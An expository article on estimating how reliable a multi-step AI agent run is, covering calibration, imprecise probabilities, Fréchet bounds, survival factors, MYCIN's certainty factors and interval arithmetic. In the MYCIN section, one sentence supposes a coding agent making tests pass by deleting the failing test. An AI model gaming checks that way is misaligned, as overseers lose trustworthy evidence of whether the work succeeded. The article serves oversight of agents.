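# Tracking uncertainty through long chains of agent reasoning: what can be computed and what must be approximated

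## What it means to track uncertainty through many steps

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as reading files, running commands and calling other software. It uses the result of each action to choose the next. A run is the whole series, from the request to the final result. Runs can last dozens or hundreds of steps, and any step can go wrong. Whoever oversees the agent wants to know how likely the whole run is to have succeeded, but often has little information beyond a judgement of each step, which may itself be vague. The question is whether anyone can combine these judgements into a trustworthy figure with a practical amount of computation. Researchers in probability and complexity theory worked on versions of this question long before AI agents existed.

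### Steps that use earlier steps

Suppose a user tells an agent that a nightly job keeps crashing. The agent reads the log file, infers that a date in the wrong format causes the crash, edits the code that parses dates, and reports that it has fixed the bug. If the inference is wrong, even a correctly written edit won't fix the bug, and the report is false even though it describes the edit accurately. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a starting state followed by alternating actions and observations, and lets the confidence in each action depend on everything before it. For the same reason, *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) treats an agent's uncertainty as a property of the whole sequence of decisions, which separate scores for each decision do not capture.

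A *step confidence* is the probability, or range of probabilities, that one step of a run is correct. *Run reliability* is the probability that the whole run reaches its goal. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) frames run reliability as the question of whether an agent can fix a bug through a sequence of file edits, shell commands and test runs. The estimate depends on what the estimator has seen, which may be only the task description, half a run, or a finished patch.

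A step can be counted as correct if it meets its local goal. The edit in the example was correct in this sense, because it did exactly what the mistaken diagnosis called for. One could instead count a step as correct only if the run can still succeed after it, in which case the edit may be incorrect. Lin and colleagues point out that this second convention makes steps easy to combine, but that nobody can observe during the run whether a successful continuation still exists, and estimating that is the original problem again. Most work therefore labels steps by their local goals and has to deal with the dependence between them.

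Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the observed frequency of success, so 97% of the steps an agent assigns a confidence of 0.97 are right. An agent that gets 97% of its steps right and assigns 0.97 to each is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help identify the wrong 3%. Calibration at each step also doesn't guarantee calibration for the whole run. Lin and colleagues prove that the product of perfectly calibrated step confidences can overstate or understate a run's reliability, because the outcomes of different steps may be positively or negatively correlated.

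### What a range adds to a single number

Say the developer of the bug-fixing agent has a log of 300 earlier edits, of which 291 were right. The natural estimate for the next edit is 0.97, and by the usual normal approximation a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.95 to 0.99. Now suppose the log held 10,000 edits, with 9,700 right. The estimate is still 0.97, but the interval has shrunk to roughly 0.967 to 0.973. Somebody who hears only "0.97" cannot tell these two situations apart. "Between 0.95 and 0.99" conveys how much evidence stands behind the number, and also what the evidence leaves open: a failure rate anywhere from one step in a hundred to one in twenty. (A 95% interval can miss the true rate, so an overseer who treats it as a firm range adds an assumption.)

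An *imprecise probability* is a belief expressed as a range or set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) motivates the idea with a forecast about global temperature in 2080. If 0.75 seems a reasonable degree of belief, there seems to be no reason to prefer it to 0.75001 or 0.7497. The evidence does not settle the later digits and may not settle the first. *30 Years of Credal Networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2021) describes how American intelligence analysts in 1951 called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility" but, when asked for a number, could only place it between 0.2 and 0.8. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, thought that not giving a definite number could reflect a clear-headed judgement that the evidence makes any such number arbitrary, rather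 than a failure of nerve.

For a single step, one can average over the uncertainty about the failure rate, get 0.97, and bet accordingly. That number is not enough for many steps governed by the same unknown rate, because the average of a product is generally different from the product of the averages. A Bayesian can handle this by carrying a whole distribution over possible rates through the calculation. Advocates of imprecise probability go further and decline to choose that distribution when nothing supports the choice.

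The standard mathematical form of such a belief is a *credal set*, which *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2014) defines as a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that the set includes its edges, and "convex" means that it includes every mixture of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion and the committee as a whole represents the belief. The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest value that any member gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. *Imprecise Probability I* interprets these values as prices. If a ticket pays 1 when the step is correct, someone with the range from 0.95 to 0.99 would buy it at any price up to 0.95 and sell it at any price from 0.99 upward.

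For a single step that is either right or wrong, the credal set is the interval, and its two ends are its *extreme distributions*, the ones that are not mixtures of others. With several events, a credal set can hold information that separate intervals lose. In Daniel Ellsberg's well-known problem, an urn holds 90 marbles, 30 of them red and the rest blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of blue lies between 0 and 2/3, and so does that of yellow. In every distribution in the credal set, the two add up to exactly 2/3, which can't be worked out from the two intervals alone. Similarly, if the agent's diagnosis and its edit both depend on whether the log file is up to date, a credal set over both steps can record the link. But the distributions become large as steps are added. Twenty right-or-wrong steps have $2^{20}$ possible patterns, a little over a million, and each distribution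 in the set assigns a probability to every pattern.

### Sound, tight and cheap

Each distribution in a credal set implies a value for run reliability. The smallest and largest of these values are the endpoints of the exact interval, which is the best answer the given information supports. Computing this interval, or approximating it closely enough, is the difficult part.

A combined estimate should be *sound*, meaning that the truth lies inside it; *tight*, meaning narrow enough for somebody to act on; and *fast* to compute, preferably fast enough to redo while the run is still going. Meeting two of these demands is easy. The interval from 0 to 1 is always sound and takes no computation, but it is *vacuous*, the term for a bound or credal set that rules nothing out. Multiplying the midpoints of all the step ranges takes almost no computation and gives a single number, but with no guarantee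 that it is near the truth. Trying every combination of extreme distributions is sound and tight in many models, but with two extremes per step, the number of combinations doubles for each added step. The important question is when a method can meet all three demands.

Soundness here always depends on correct input ranges and assumptions. If the agent's true success rate on some step is 0.90 but the range given for that step starts at 0.95, correct arithmetic will still produce a wrong interval. The same happens if the calculation assumes that steps are independent and they are not.

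A method can approximate the exact interval from outside or inside. An *outer bound* is guaranteed to contain the exact interval, so it is sound but may be too wide. An *inner bound* lies within the exact interval and may miss the worst case. For example, a program computes an inner bound if it tries a thousand distributions from the credal set and reports the lowest and highest reliability it finds. Both values are possible, but a distribution it didn't try may give a lower reliability.

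Suppose the exact interval for a run's reliability is 0.60 to 0.80, the outer bound is 0.50 to 0.90, and the inner bound is 0.65 to 0.75. An overseer who accepts only runs with a guaranteed reliability of at least 0.62 should reject this one. Using the inner bound, they would accept it and break their own rule, and nothing in the output would reveal the mistake. An overseer with a threshold of 0.55 should accept the run, but would reject it if they used the outer bound, wasting a good run. How tight a bound needs to be depends on the decision. For a threshold of 0.40, the outer bound is tight enough, since its lower end is 0.50.

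### What "hard to compute" means

Complexity theorists measure how the number of basic operations in a calculation grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if that number stays below a fixed power of the input size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, up to a constant factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* compares two ancient procedures. Euclid's algorithm, which tests whether two numbers share a factor, needs a number of divisions proportional to the number of digits. Trial division, which looks for a number's factors by trying every smaller number, needs a number of divisions proportional to the number itself. Going from 20 digits to 40 doubles the work for Euclid's algorithm and squares it for trial division.

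Treating polynomial time as "fast" is a convention, and it has critics. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, tells how Jack Edmonds, who in 1965 had found a clever way to pair up the points of a network, chose the word "good" to distinguish it from listing every possible pairing. Recht regards the later attempts to define efficiency rigorously as a history of failure. An algorithm that takes $n^{100}$ operations runs in polynomial time but is too slow to be useful. The distinction between polynomial and exponential time is still helpful for chains of steps, because a method whose running time doubles with every added step soon becomes unusable on any machine.

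*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, however long it takes to find. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a painstaking search to solve although anyone can see at a glance whether the finished picture is right. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check the 44,850 pairs in a proposed group, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying them all. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Whether such an algorithm exists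 is the P versus NP question, which is still open, so an NP-hardness result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P does not equal NP.

*#P-hard* (read "sharp-P-hard") is the corresponding label for counting problems, where the task is to find how many solutions exist. In an NP problem, the task is only to decide whether one exists. Computing probabilities is closely related to counting. If all patterns of right and wrong steps were equally likely, run reliability would be the number of patterns in which the run succeeds divided by the total number of patterns. According to Mauá and colleagues, Roth proved in 1996 that computing probabilities in Bayesian networks (diagrams of variables and their dependences, with a table of probabilities for each variable) is #P-hard. The probabilities in these networks are all precise, so part of the difficulty arises even without imprecision.

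Older papers often make a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT needs time exponential in its number of variables $n$. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the solutions, in time whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. Results that assumed the hypothesis have lost that support, but Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that they are not necessarily false. NP-hardness and #P-hardness never depended on the hypothesis. The refutation has had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of OpenAI's two versions amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers any input that fits in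 a computer.

When the exact answer takes too much computation, an approximation with a known error may do. Some algorithms guarantee an answer within a fixed ratio of the best one. In 1976 Christofides and Serdyukov independently found a polynomial-time method for a common form of the travelling salesman problem whose tour is never more than 1.5 times the shortest. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) reports that the first improvement came in 2020 and lowered the 1.5 by $1/10^{36}$. An *approximation scheme* is far more useful, because the user chooses the error, say 10% or 1%, and the scheme finds an answer within it. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed error, though usually more slowly as the error shrinks. The answer can fall on the unsafe side of the exact value, but the user can correct for this because the error is known. If a scheme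 with an error of 1% puts the lower probability at 0.50, the exact value is at least 0.50/1.01, so 0.495 is a sound floor.

All these labels describe the worst case within a class of problems. Formally, the running time for each input size is the maximum over all inputs of that size, so one family of hard inputs can make a class hard even if most of its members are easy. Fortnow grants in *Computational Complexity* that P could differ from NP while existing solvers work fine on the problems people care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* give the usual defence of worst-case analysis, that it is often a more reliable guide than average-case analysis unless one makes fairly specific assumptions. An average-case analysis of agents would have to assume what a typical run looks like, and that changes with every new model and task.

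A particular run may therefore be quick to solve exactly even when the general problem is NP-hard. A narrower class of problems, such as chains in which each step depends only on the one before, may have a fast exact method. The length of the chain also matters. If each of 20 steps has two extreme distributions, a computer can go through the roughly one million combinations quickly, provided that each is quick to evaluate. With 200 steps, there are about $10^{60}$ combinations, which is too many to check.

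### The running example

An agent makes a run of 20 steps, each with a step confidence between 0.95 and 0.99. No later step repairs an earlier mistake, and the run reaches its goal only if all 20 steps are correct. What is the run reliability?

The last condition is a simplification, since real agents do rerun failed tests and undo bad edits. The rest of the statement is deliberately incomplete because information about real runs tends to be incomplete too. It does not specify whether mistakes cluster, so that an agent that misreads the log at step 1 is also more likely to make a mistake at step 12. It also does not specify whether the 20 true probabilities are equal or vary within the range, or whether "between 0.95 and 0.99" applies to each step by itself or to each step given that all earlier steps were correct. Each way of filling these gaps defines a different credal set over the million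 patterns, with its own exact interval for the run.

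## Multiplying and adding step confidences

The run in the example needs every step to be correct, so its reliability is the probability that all 20 steps are correct. Simple rules can bound this probability with about 20 additions or multiplications each. They give very different answers because they use different information about how the steps are related.

### Multiplying independent steps

Two steps are independent if learning whether one was correct doesn't change the probability that the other was. If all the steps are independent, run reliability $R$ is the product

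$$R = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n ,$$

where $p_t$ is the *marginal* probability that step $t$ is correct, meaning the share of all runs in which it is correct, whatever happened at the other steps. The product rises whenever any factor rises. Its smallest value in the running example is therefore $0.95^{20}$, about 0.358, and its largest is $0.99^{20}$, about 0.818. These endpoints are the same whether the 20 true probabilities are equal or vary within the range, so that gap in the statement of the example turns out not to matter.

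A range of four percentage points for each step has become a range of 46 points for the run, because an agent that fails at one step in twenty is much less reliable over many steps than one that fails at one in a hundred. Only better information about the steps can narrow the range. An overseer who wants a reliability of at least 0.8 over 20 independent steps needs each step to be correct with probability at least 0.989.

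Independence is hard to defend for an agent, though, because each step uses the results of earlier ones.

### Adding failure probabilities

Some guarantees survive without independence. The run fails if at least one step fails, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The run also can't be more reliable than its least reliable step. Together these facts give

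$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_{t=1}^{n}(1-p_t)\Big) \;\le\; R \;\le\; \min_t p_t .$$

These are the *Fréchet bounds*, which were implicit in George Boole's work and which Maurice Fréchet derived explicitly in 1935. They hold under any kind of dependence between the steps. In the running example, the failure probabilities can add up to $20 \times 0.05 = 1$, so the lower end is 0. The upper end is 0.99, so the interval rules out almost no values.

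A run's chance of success can really be zero even when each step usually succeeds. Suppose each of 20 steps processes a different data file. Exactly one file in every batch is corrupt, it is equally likely to be any of them, and the agent always mishandles corrupt files. Each step then succeeds in 95% of runs, but every run fails. A run can also succeed as often as each of its steps. Suppose 1% of runs start from a stale copy of the data that spoils every step, and nothing else goes wrong. Each step then succeeds in 99% of runs, and so does the whole chain. If the overseer has only a marginal range for each step, the credal set includes both situations.

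Adding failure probabilities works much better when failures are few. The two rules compare as follows when each step is correct with probability exactly 0.99.

| Number of steps | Guaranteed under any dependence | Product, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.951 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.818 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.605 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.366 |

Multiplying the step confidences gives the probability that every step is correct if the steps are independent, while subtracting the summed failure probabilities from 1 gives a lower bound that holds under any dependence. The two results differ by at most half the square of that sum, which is at most 0.02 when the sum is 0.2 or less. To keep the lower bound at 0.8 over 20 steps, each step needs a confidence of 0.99, compared with 0.989 for the same result under independence. At 0.99 per step, the lower bound falls to 0 by 100 steps.

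*On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (Adams and Levine, 1975) studies the same problem for logical arguments. It defines the *uncertainty* of a proposition as the probability that it is false, and builds on two theorems. First, the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. Second, if the argument needs all its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can equal that sum, or 1 if the sum is larger. An argument that needs $1/\varepsilon$ premises, each of uncertainty $\varepsilon$, can therefore have a conclusion that is certainly false. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ that is 20 premises, the length of the running example. The paper starts from the lottery paradox, in which each ticket will very probably lose but the conclusion that all of them will lose is certainly false. The batch with one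 corrupt file has the same structure as a lottery with 20 tickets.

Adams and Levine were mostly interested in reducing uncertainty by drawing conclusions that don't need every premise to be true. Take a telephone survey with 1,000 reports of the form "this person is a Democrat", each with an uncertainty of 0.02. These reports guarantee no minimum probability that all 1,000 people are Democrats, but the conclusion that more than 900 are has an uncertainty of at most $0.02/(1-0.9) = 0.2$, however the errors depend on one another.

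This kind of redundancy never gives a better guarantee than a single premise, and can give a worse one, when the premises are consistent and equally uncertain and their dependence is unknown. If three premises have an uncertainty of 0.1 each, the conclusion that at least two are true can have an uncertainty of 0.15, compared with 0.028 if their errors are independent. So an agent that checks its work in three ways and goes with the majority may be less reliable than an agent with one check. This happens if each pair of checks fails together in a separate 5% of cases, so that each check is wrong 10% of the time and the majority is wrong 15% of the time.

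The difference between the worst case and the independent case measures how much an argument depends on an unstated assumption of independence. Adams and Levine call inferences "deceptively deductive" when they are logically valid but get their credibility from independence. The running example's floor of 0.358 comes entirely from this assumption, since without it the floor is 0.

They also point out that the worst cases involve extreme dependence, which people don't normally have in mind when they list their premises. That seems right for agents too. An agent that makes exactly one mistake in every run would be unusual. A misread log or an outdated file usually causes several failures together, which raises the run's reliability above the product of the step confidences. But this is an expectation about agents, and the marginal ranges provide no evidence for it.

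### Multiplying survival factors

All these results are for plain factual premises. Adams and Levine note that if an argument has conditional premises ("if this, then that"), products of probabilities can sometimes replace sums of uncertainties. The same improvement applies to runs if each step's confidence is conditional on the steps before it.

The *survival factor* $q_t$ is the probability that step $t$ succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. The first two steps are both correct with probability $q_1 q_2$, by the definition of conditional probability. Continuing in this way gives the chain rule

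$$R = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n ,$$

which holds for any dependence between the steps, provided that each conditional probability is defined. If the range from 0.95 to 0.99 applies to each survival factor, the exact interval for run reliability is again 0.358 to 0.818. The bounds are sound without any independence assumption, and no narrower interval would be, because a run whose survival factors are all 0.95 has a reliability of 0.358 and one whose factors are all 0.99 has a reliability of 0.818.

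Asserting that all the survival factors lie between 0.95 and 0.99 is a much stronger claim about the agent than asserting the same range for the marginals, because it rules out both extreme cases. In the batch with one corrupt file, the first survival factor is 19/20, and the second is 18/19, or about 0.947, which is already below the range. The factor falls to 1/2 at step 19 and to 0 at step 20, because a run that has not yet met the corrupt file is certain to meet it then. In the stale data case, every factor after the first is 1, which is above the range, because a correct first step proves that the data are fresh.

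The same 20 pairs of numbers give a range of 0.358–0.818 or 0–0.99, depending on what the step confidences are conditional on. A faster algorithm would not resolve this. The overseer has to find out which kind of confidence they have, and this can be surprisingly unclear.

Step confidences estimated from a log of all steps in all runs are marginals, because the log includes steps that the agent took after it had already made a mistake. Estimating survival factors requires discarding every step that follows a mistake, which quickly shrinks the sample. With 300 labelled runs and a true survival factor of 0.95 at every step, on average about 113 runs reach step 20 without a mistake, and only 24 reach step 50. Lin and colleagues note that the standard error of the estimate grows in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of surviving runs.

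Asking the agent takes less work, but its answer is ambiguous. If the agent assumes its earlier work is correct when it rates the next step, the rating is something like a survival factor, but not if it lowers the rating because it suspects an earlier mistake. Lin and colleagues warn that the confidences being multiplied aren't guaranteed to be conditional on the success of all earlier steps, since the history the agent sees may contain hidden errors. They recommend estimating the probability that the next step fails given the observed history and no earlier errors. The survival factor is the corresponding success probability, averaged over all error-free histories that reach the step. A range that holds for every such history therefore also holds for the survival factor, so an overseer who can justify such a range for each step may multiply the ranges.

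### How dependence shifts the product

People often multiply marginals anyway, because they have nothing else. Lin and colleagues work out how wrong the result can be. Their first proposition is that calibrated steps don't guarantee a calibrated product. They show this with an agent that takes two steps, whose outcomes both depend on one fair coin flip. In one version, both steps succeed on heads. In the other, the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails. Each step succeeds half the time in both versions, so a constant confidence of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated and the product is 1/4. The true reliability is 1/2 in the first version and 0 in the second.

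For two steps with correlation $\rho$, the exact formula is

$$R = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

The coin examples are the cases $\rho = 1$ and $\rho = -1$. The more reliable two steps are, the less negative their correlation can be. If each has a marginal of 0.95, the product is 0.9025, and the true probability that both succeed can be as high as 0.95 but no lower than 0.90, where the correlation is about −0.05. Even a correlation this small can make the product far too high over many steps. In the batch with one corrupt file, every pair of steps has exactly this correlation, −1/19, and the 20-step run has a reliability of 0, while the product is 0.358. In a log of 300 runs, a correlation this small between any two particular steps would be hard to tell from chance.

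Even knowing the pairwise correlations exactly would not be enough, since they don't determine the joint distribution of more than two steps. For example, suppose two steps each succeed independently with probability 1/2, and a third succeeds exactly when the first two have the same outcome. Any two of the three steps are independent, but all three succeed with probability 1/4, whereas multiplying their individual probabilities gives 1/8.

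The second proposition covers runs of any length $T$. Start with the product of marginals and replace them with survival factors one at a time, from the first step to the last. The two products agree at the first step, where $q_1 = p_1$. Adding up the changes at the later steps gives

$$R-\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t=\sum_{k=2}^{T}\Big(\prod_{t<k}q_t\Big)\,(q_k-p_k)\,\Big(\prod_{t>k}p_t\Big).$$

Each change is proportional to the gap between a step's survival factor and its marginal. That gap depends on a correlation:

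$$q_k = p_k + \rho_k\,\sqrt{\Big(\frac{1}{R_{k-1}}-1\Big)\,p_k\,(1-p_k)} .$$

Here $R_{k-1}$ is the probability that the first $k-1$ steps are all correct, and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between step $k$ being correct and all earlier steps being correct. The term in large brackets grows as $R_{k-1}$ falls. With a marginal of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.1, the survival factor exceeds the marginal by 0.007 when $R_{k-1}$ is 0.9, and by 0.022 when it is 0.5. A weak correlation can therefore change the result considerably in a long run, even if it hardly matters in a short one.

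All the terms in these formulas can be estimated from labelled runs. Lin and colleagues also use the formulas to derive a simpler bound, in which the error of the product is at most the sum of the absolute gaps $|q_k - p_k|$. The identity is exact for runs of any length, but the bound soon becomes useless. For a 20-step run with survival factors of 0.9, it exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13, and any two probabilities differ by at most 1.

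For an overseer, the signs of the terms in the identity matter more than their sizes. If success at each step is positively correlated or uncorrelated with having made no earlier errors, no term is negative and the true reliability is at least the product of marginals. The product is too pessimistic when mistakes cluster, because clustering concentrates the failures in fewer runs and leaves more runs without any. This runs against the common intuition that a long run must be worse than the product suggests because errors feed on each other.

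This gives the overseer an intermediate option in the running example. If they know only the marginal ranges but can establish that none of these correlations is negative, the exact interval is 0.358 to 0.99. The lower bound is as high as under independence, but the assumption is weaker and easier to believe. That assumption still needs evidence, because the corrupt-file case violates it with correlations that are small for most of the run.

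It also follows that positive dependence can't explain overconfidence. Suppose an agent reports 0.99 at each of 20 steps, the true probability of success at each step is 0.95, and clustering raises the run's reliability from 0.358 to 0.45. The product of the reported confidences is 0.818, about 0.37 too high. The inflated step confidences contribute an error of 0.46, and clustering reduces it by 0.09. Lin and colleagues conclude that a large overestimate calls for checking the reported confidences separately, and their experiments with agents show the same pattern.

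Calibrating each step solves only part of the problem. It makes the reported confidences equal the marginals on average, but they can still rise and fall together from run to run. When they do, the average of their product differs from the product of their averages. Lin and colleagues also bound this bias. They leave open what would make the product itself calibrated, meaning that 80% of the runs with a product of 0.8 succeed.

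### What counts as a correct step

In both propositions, people label a step correct if it achieves its local goal. Another convention counts a step as correct only if the run can still succeed after it. In the earlier example, a coin makes the first step succeed on heads and the second on tails. Under the new convention, the first step counts as incorrect on heads, because the second is bound to fail, and on tails the first step itself fails. Its true success rate is therefore 0, and the agent's confidence of 1/2 is miscalibrated. As Lin and colleagues acknowledge, this convention removes the counterexample, but nobody can observe its labels during the run.

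The propositions also assume that the run succeeds exactly when every step does. This assumption can fail in two ways. If a later step can repair an earlier mistake, some runs with a failed step still reach their goal. The product of survival factors is then the probability of a flawless run, so 0.358 is still a valid lower bound in the running example, but 0.818 is no longer an upper bound. A run can also fail even though every step is correct, if something goes wrong that no step label covers, such as a misunderstanding of what the user wanted. Only the upper bound holds then, so this second case is more dangerous for an overseer who relies on the lower bound.

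### MYCIN's certainty factors

Programmers were already chaining uncertain steps in the 1970s, using combination rules whose assumptions became clear only years later. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections, reasoned with if-then rules collected from medical experts. Its creators, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, attached a *certainty factor* to these rules, a number between −1 and 1 for how much the evidence should change belief in the conclusion. Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* illustrates the arithmetic with a Mr. Holmes, whose neighbours telephone to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Their calls give a combined factor of 0.95 for the alarm having sounded, and the alarm gives a factor of 0.99 for a burglary. MYCIN's method multiplies the two to get a factor of 0.94 for a burglary. Where a rule requires several conditions at once,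 the method takes the smallest of their factors.

Certainty factors measure changes in belief and are not probabilities, but multiplying them resembles the independence product. Taking the smallest factor resembles the upper Fréchet bound, which is correct only if the failures overlap as much as possible. Twenty factors of 0.95 would give 0.358 when multiplied along a chain of rules, but 0.95 if they were the conditions of a single rule.

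J. Barclay Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, a 1976 analysis by a different Adams from the logician, found that much of the model was equivalent to probability theory with statistical independence assumed. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, then worked out the assumptions in detail. The pieces of evidence for a hypothesis must be independent of one another once one knows whether the hypothesis is true, and the network of rules must be a tree. He added that such assumptions are "rarely true in practical applications". Heckerman traced the first assumption to the wish to keep rules modular, so that a rule has the same effect whatever else the system already knows. He also showed that taking the smallest factor violates the independence that the rest of the model requires, and that MYCIN's exact formula for chaining can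 have no probabilistic interpretation. (His later article treats that formula as a close approximation to one.)

Applying the chaining rule from A to B to C implicitly assumes that once one knows whether B is true, A provides no further information about C. Holmes's alarm shows how this can fail. Earthquakes can set off the alarm, so a radio report of an earthquake makes it more likely that the alarm has sounded. The report also makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake already explains the alarm, but the chaining rule would make a burglary more likely. What follows from B therefore depends on how one came to believe it. The same problem can arise when a coding agent tries to fix a bug. Passing tests are good evidence that the fix worked, but not if the agent made them pass by deleting the failing test.

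MYCIN nevertheless performed well because, as *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains, its chains of inference were short and the premises were often certain, so multiplying from one step to the next had little effect. In 1979 MYCIN's developers tested how much the exact factors mattered by rounding them to coarser scales and rerunning ten meningitis cases. When they rounded to multiples of 0.2, seven cases kept the same list of suspected organisms. Even when the only positive values left were 0.5 and 1, seven cases kept the same treatment, partly because one drug works against many organisms.

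Rounding a confidence of 0.97 to 1 makes little difference to one step, but over 20 independent steps it raises the computed reliability from 0.54 to 1. MYCIN's record shows that a rule with false assumptions can work well when little depends on combining many steps, but it is little evidence about runs where everything depends on combining them. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which Shortliffe later co-wrote with Heckerman, sets out the limits of the model he had helped to invent and recommends replacing it with belief networks, also called Bayesian networks.

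## Passing intervals from one step to the next

Multiplying survival factors and adding failure probabilities both suit a run in which every step must be correct. Real runs have retries, branches and checks, so the formula for their reliability is longer. *Interval arithmetic* carries ranges through any such formula, one operation at a time. It accounts for uncertainty about the numbers in the formula, but not for errors in the formula itself, such as wrongly assuming that steps are independent.

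### Arithmetic on intervals

Each ordinary operation has an interval version that returns the smallest and largest possible result. Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Sriboonchitta, in *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact*, list the rules:

$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\;b+d], \qquad [a,b]-[c,d]=[a-d,\;b-c].$$

The product of $[a,b]$ and $[c,d]$ runs from the smallest to the largest of $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$. Probabilities are never negative, so their product is $[ac, bd]$. Dividing by $[c,d]$ is the same as multiplying by $[1/d, 1/c]$, provided $[c,d]$ doesn't contain 0.

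To evaluate a long formula, a program splits it into single operations and replaces each with its interval version. In the running example, each survival factor lies between 0.95 and 0.99, so the interval for their product is [0.9025, 0.9801] after two steps and [0.358, 0.818] after 20. The program stores two numbers between steps and does two multiplications per step.

The method is sound because every operation returns all the results that its inputs could produce. If the true inputs lie in their intervals, the first result lies in its interval, and so does every later result that builds on it. (On a real computer, the program must also round lower ends down and upper ends up.)

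The final interval is exact if each variable occurs only once in the formula. The two inputs to any operation then share no variables, so every pair of values from their intervals can occur together.

### One unknown in two places

Suppose an agent works from a local copy of a file that other people also edit. A current copy stays current through the next step with probability 0.9, and the agent refreshes a stale copy with probability 0.8. If the copy is current with probability $p$ before the step, the probability that it is current afterwards is

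$$0.9\,p+0.8\,(1-p).$$

Suppose $p$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 in the formula $0.9p + 0.8(1-p)$. The first term is then in [0.36, 0.54] and the second in [0.32, 0.48], so interval arithmetic gives [0.68, 1.02]. But the formula simplifies to $0.8+0.1p$, whose exact range is [0.84, 0.86]. The computed interval is 17 times too wide, and its upper end is above 1, which is impossible for a probability. Its lower end combines $p=0.4$ in the first term with $p=0.6$ in the second. This overestimation is called the *dependency problem*, where "dependency" refers to the repeated use of $p$, not to correlation between steps.

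Cutting the upper end off at 1 is sound, but it doesn't help much over a long chain. If the agent takes 20 such steps and the overseer uses each step's interval as the input to the next, the result is [0.09, 1]. By then the starting value of $p$ has almost no effect on the exact probability, which is about 0.889.

Rewriting the formula often solves the problem. Suppose an agent gets a step right with probability $p$ between 0.95 and 0.99, and recovers from a failure with probability $r$ between 0.5 and 0.8. The step's overall success probability is $p+(1-p)r$, for which interval arithmetic gives [0.955, 1.03]. Rewriting this as $1-(1-p)(1-r)$, where each variable occurs once, gives the exact range, [0.975, 0.998]. If that range holds at each of 20 steps, given that all earlier steps succeeded, the whole chain succeeds with probability at least 0.60, compared with a lower bound of 0.40 from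 the first formula.

The same trick works for updating on evidence. Suppose a fix is right with probability $p$ between 0.7 and 0.9, and the tests pass in 95% of cases if it is right and in 10% to 20% of cases if it is wrong. With $b$ for the pass rate of wrong fixes, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a fix is right after the tests pass as $0.95p/(0.95p+(1-p)b)$. Direct evaluation gives [0.73, 1.27]. Dividing through by the numerator gives

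$$\frac{1}{1+(1/p-1)\,b/0.95},$$

and the exact range, [0.917, 0.988]. Kosheleva and colleagues rewrite $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$ in this way. They also show that rewriting can't always work. The smallest value of $x_1^3-x_1x_2$ for $x_1$ between 0 and 1 depends on the square root of $x_2$, which no sequence of the usual interval operations can produce. Elementary calculus finds it easily, though, so a formula that defeats interval arithmetic needn't be hard.

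Interval arithmetic stays exact when a variable is repeated if all its occurrences push the result in the same direction. Kreinovich, Longpré and Buckley give the example $x_1+x_1x_2$ in *Are There Efficient Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Straightforward Interval Computations*. Interval arithmetic is exact here if $x_2$ can't be negative. But if $x_2=-1$ and $x_1$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, it gives [−0.2, 0.2], although the true value is 0. The interval for the running example stays exact if all 20 steps share one unknown success rate, because every occurrence of that rate pushes the result in the same direction.

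If a formula never falls when any of its variables rises, setting every variable to its lower end gives the exact lower end of the result, and setting every variable to its upper end gives the exact upper end. Two ordinary evaluations are then enough, however complicated the formula. Run reliability behaves this way whenever making a step more reliable never makes the run less reliable. Quantities that help in one place and hurt in another are harder to handle. For example, a checker that raises more alarms catches more mistakes but also stops more good runs.

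Without such a shortcut, an overseer who gets a wide interval may not know whether the agent or the interval arithmetic made it wide. Kreinovich and colleagues prove that deciding whether straightforward interval evaluation is exact for a given formula and given intervals is itself NP-hard.

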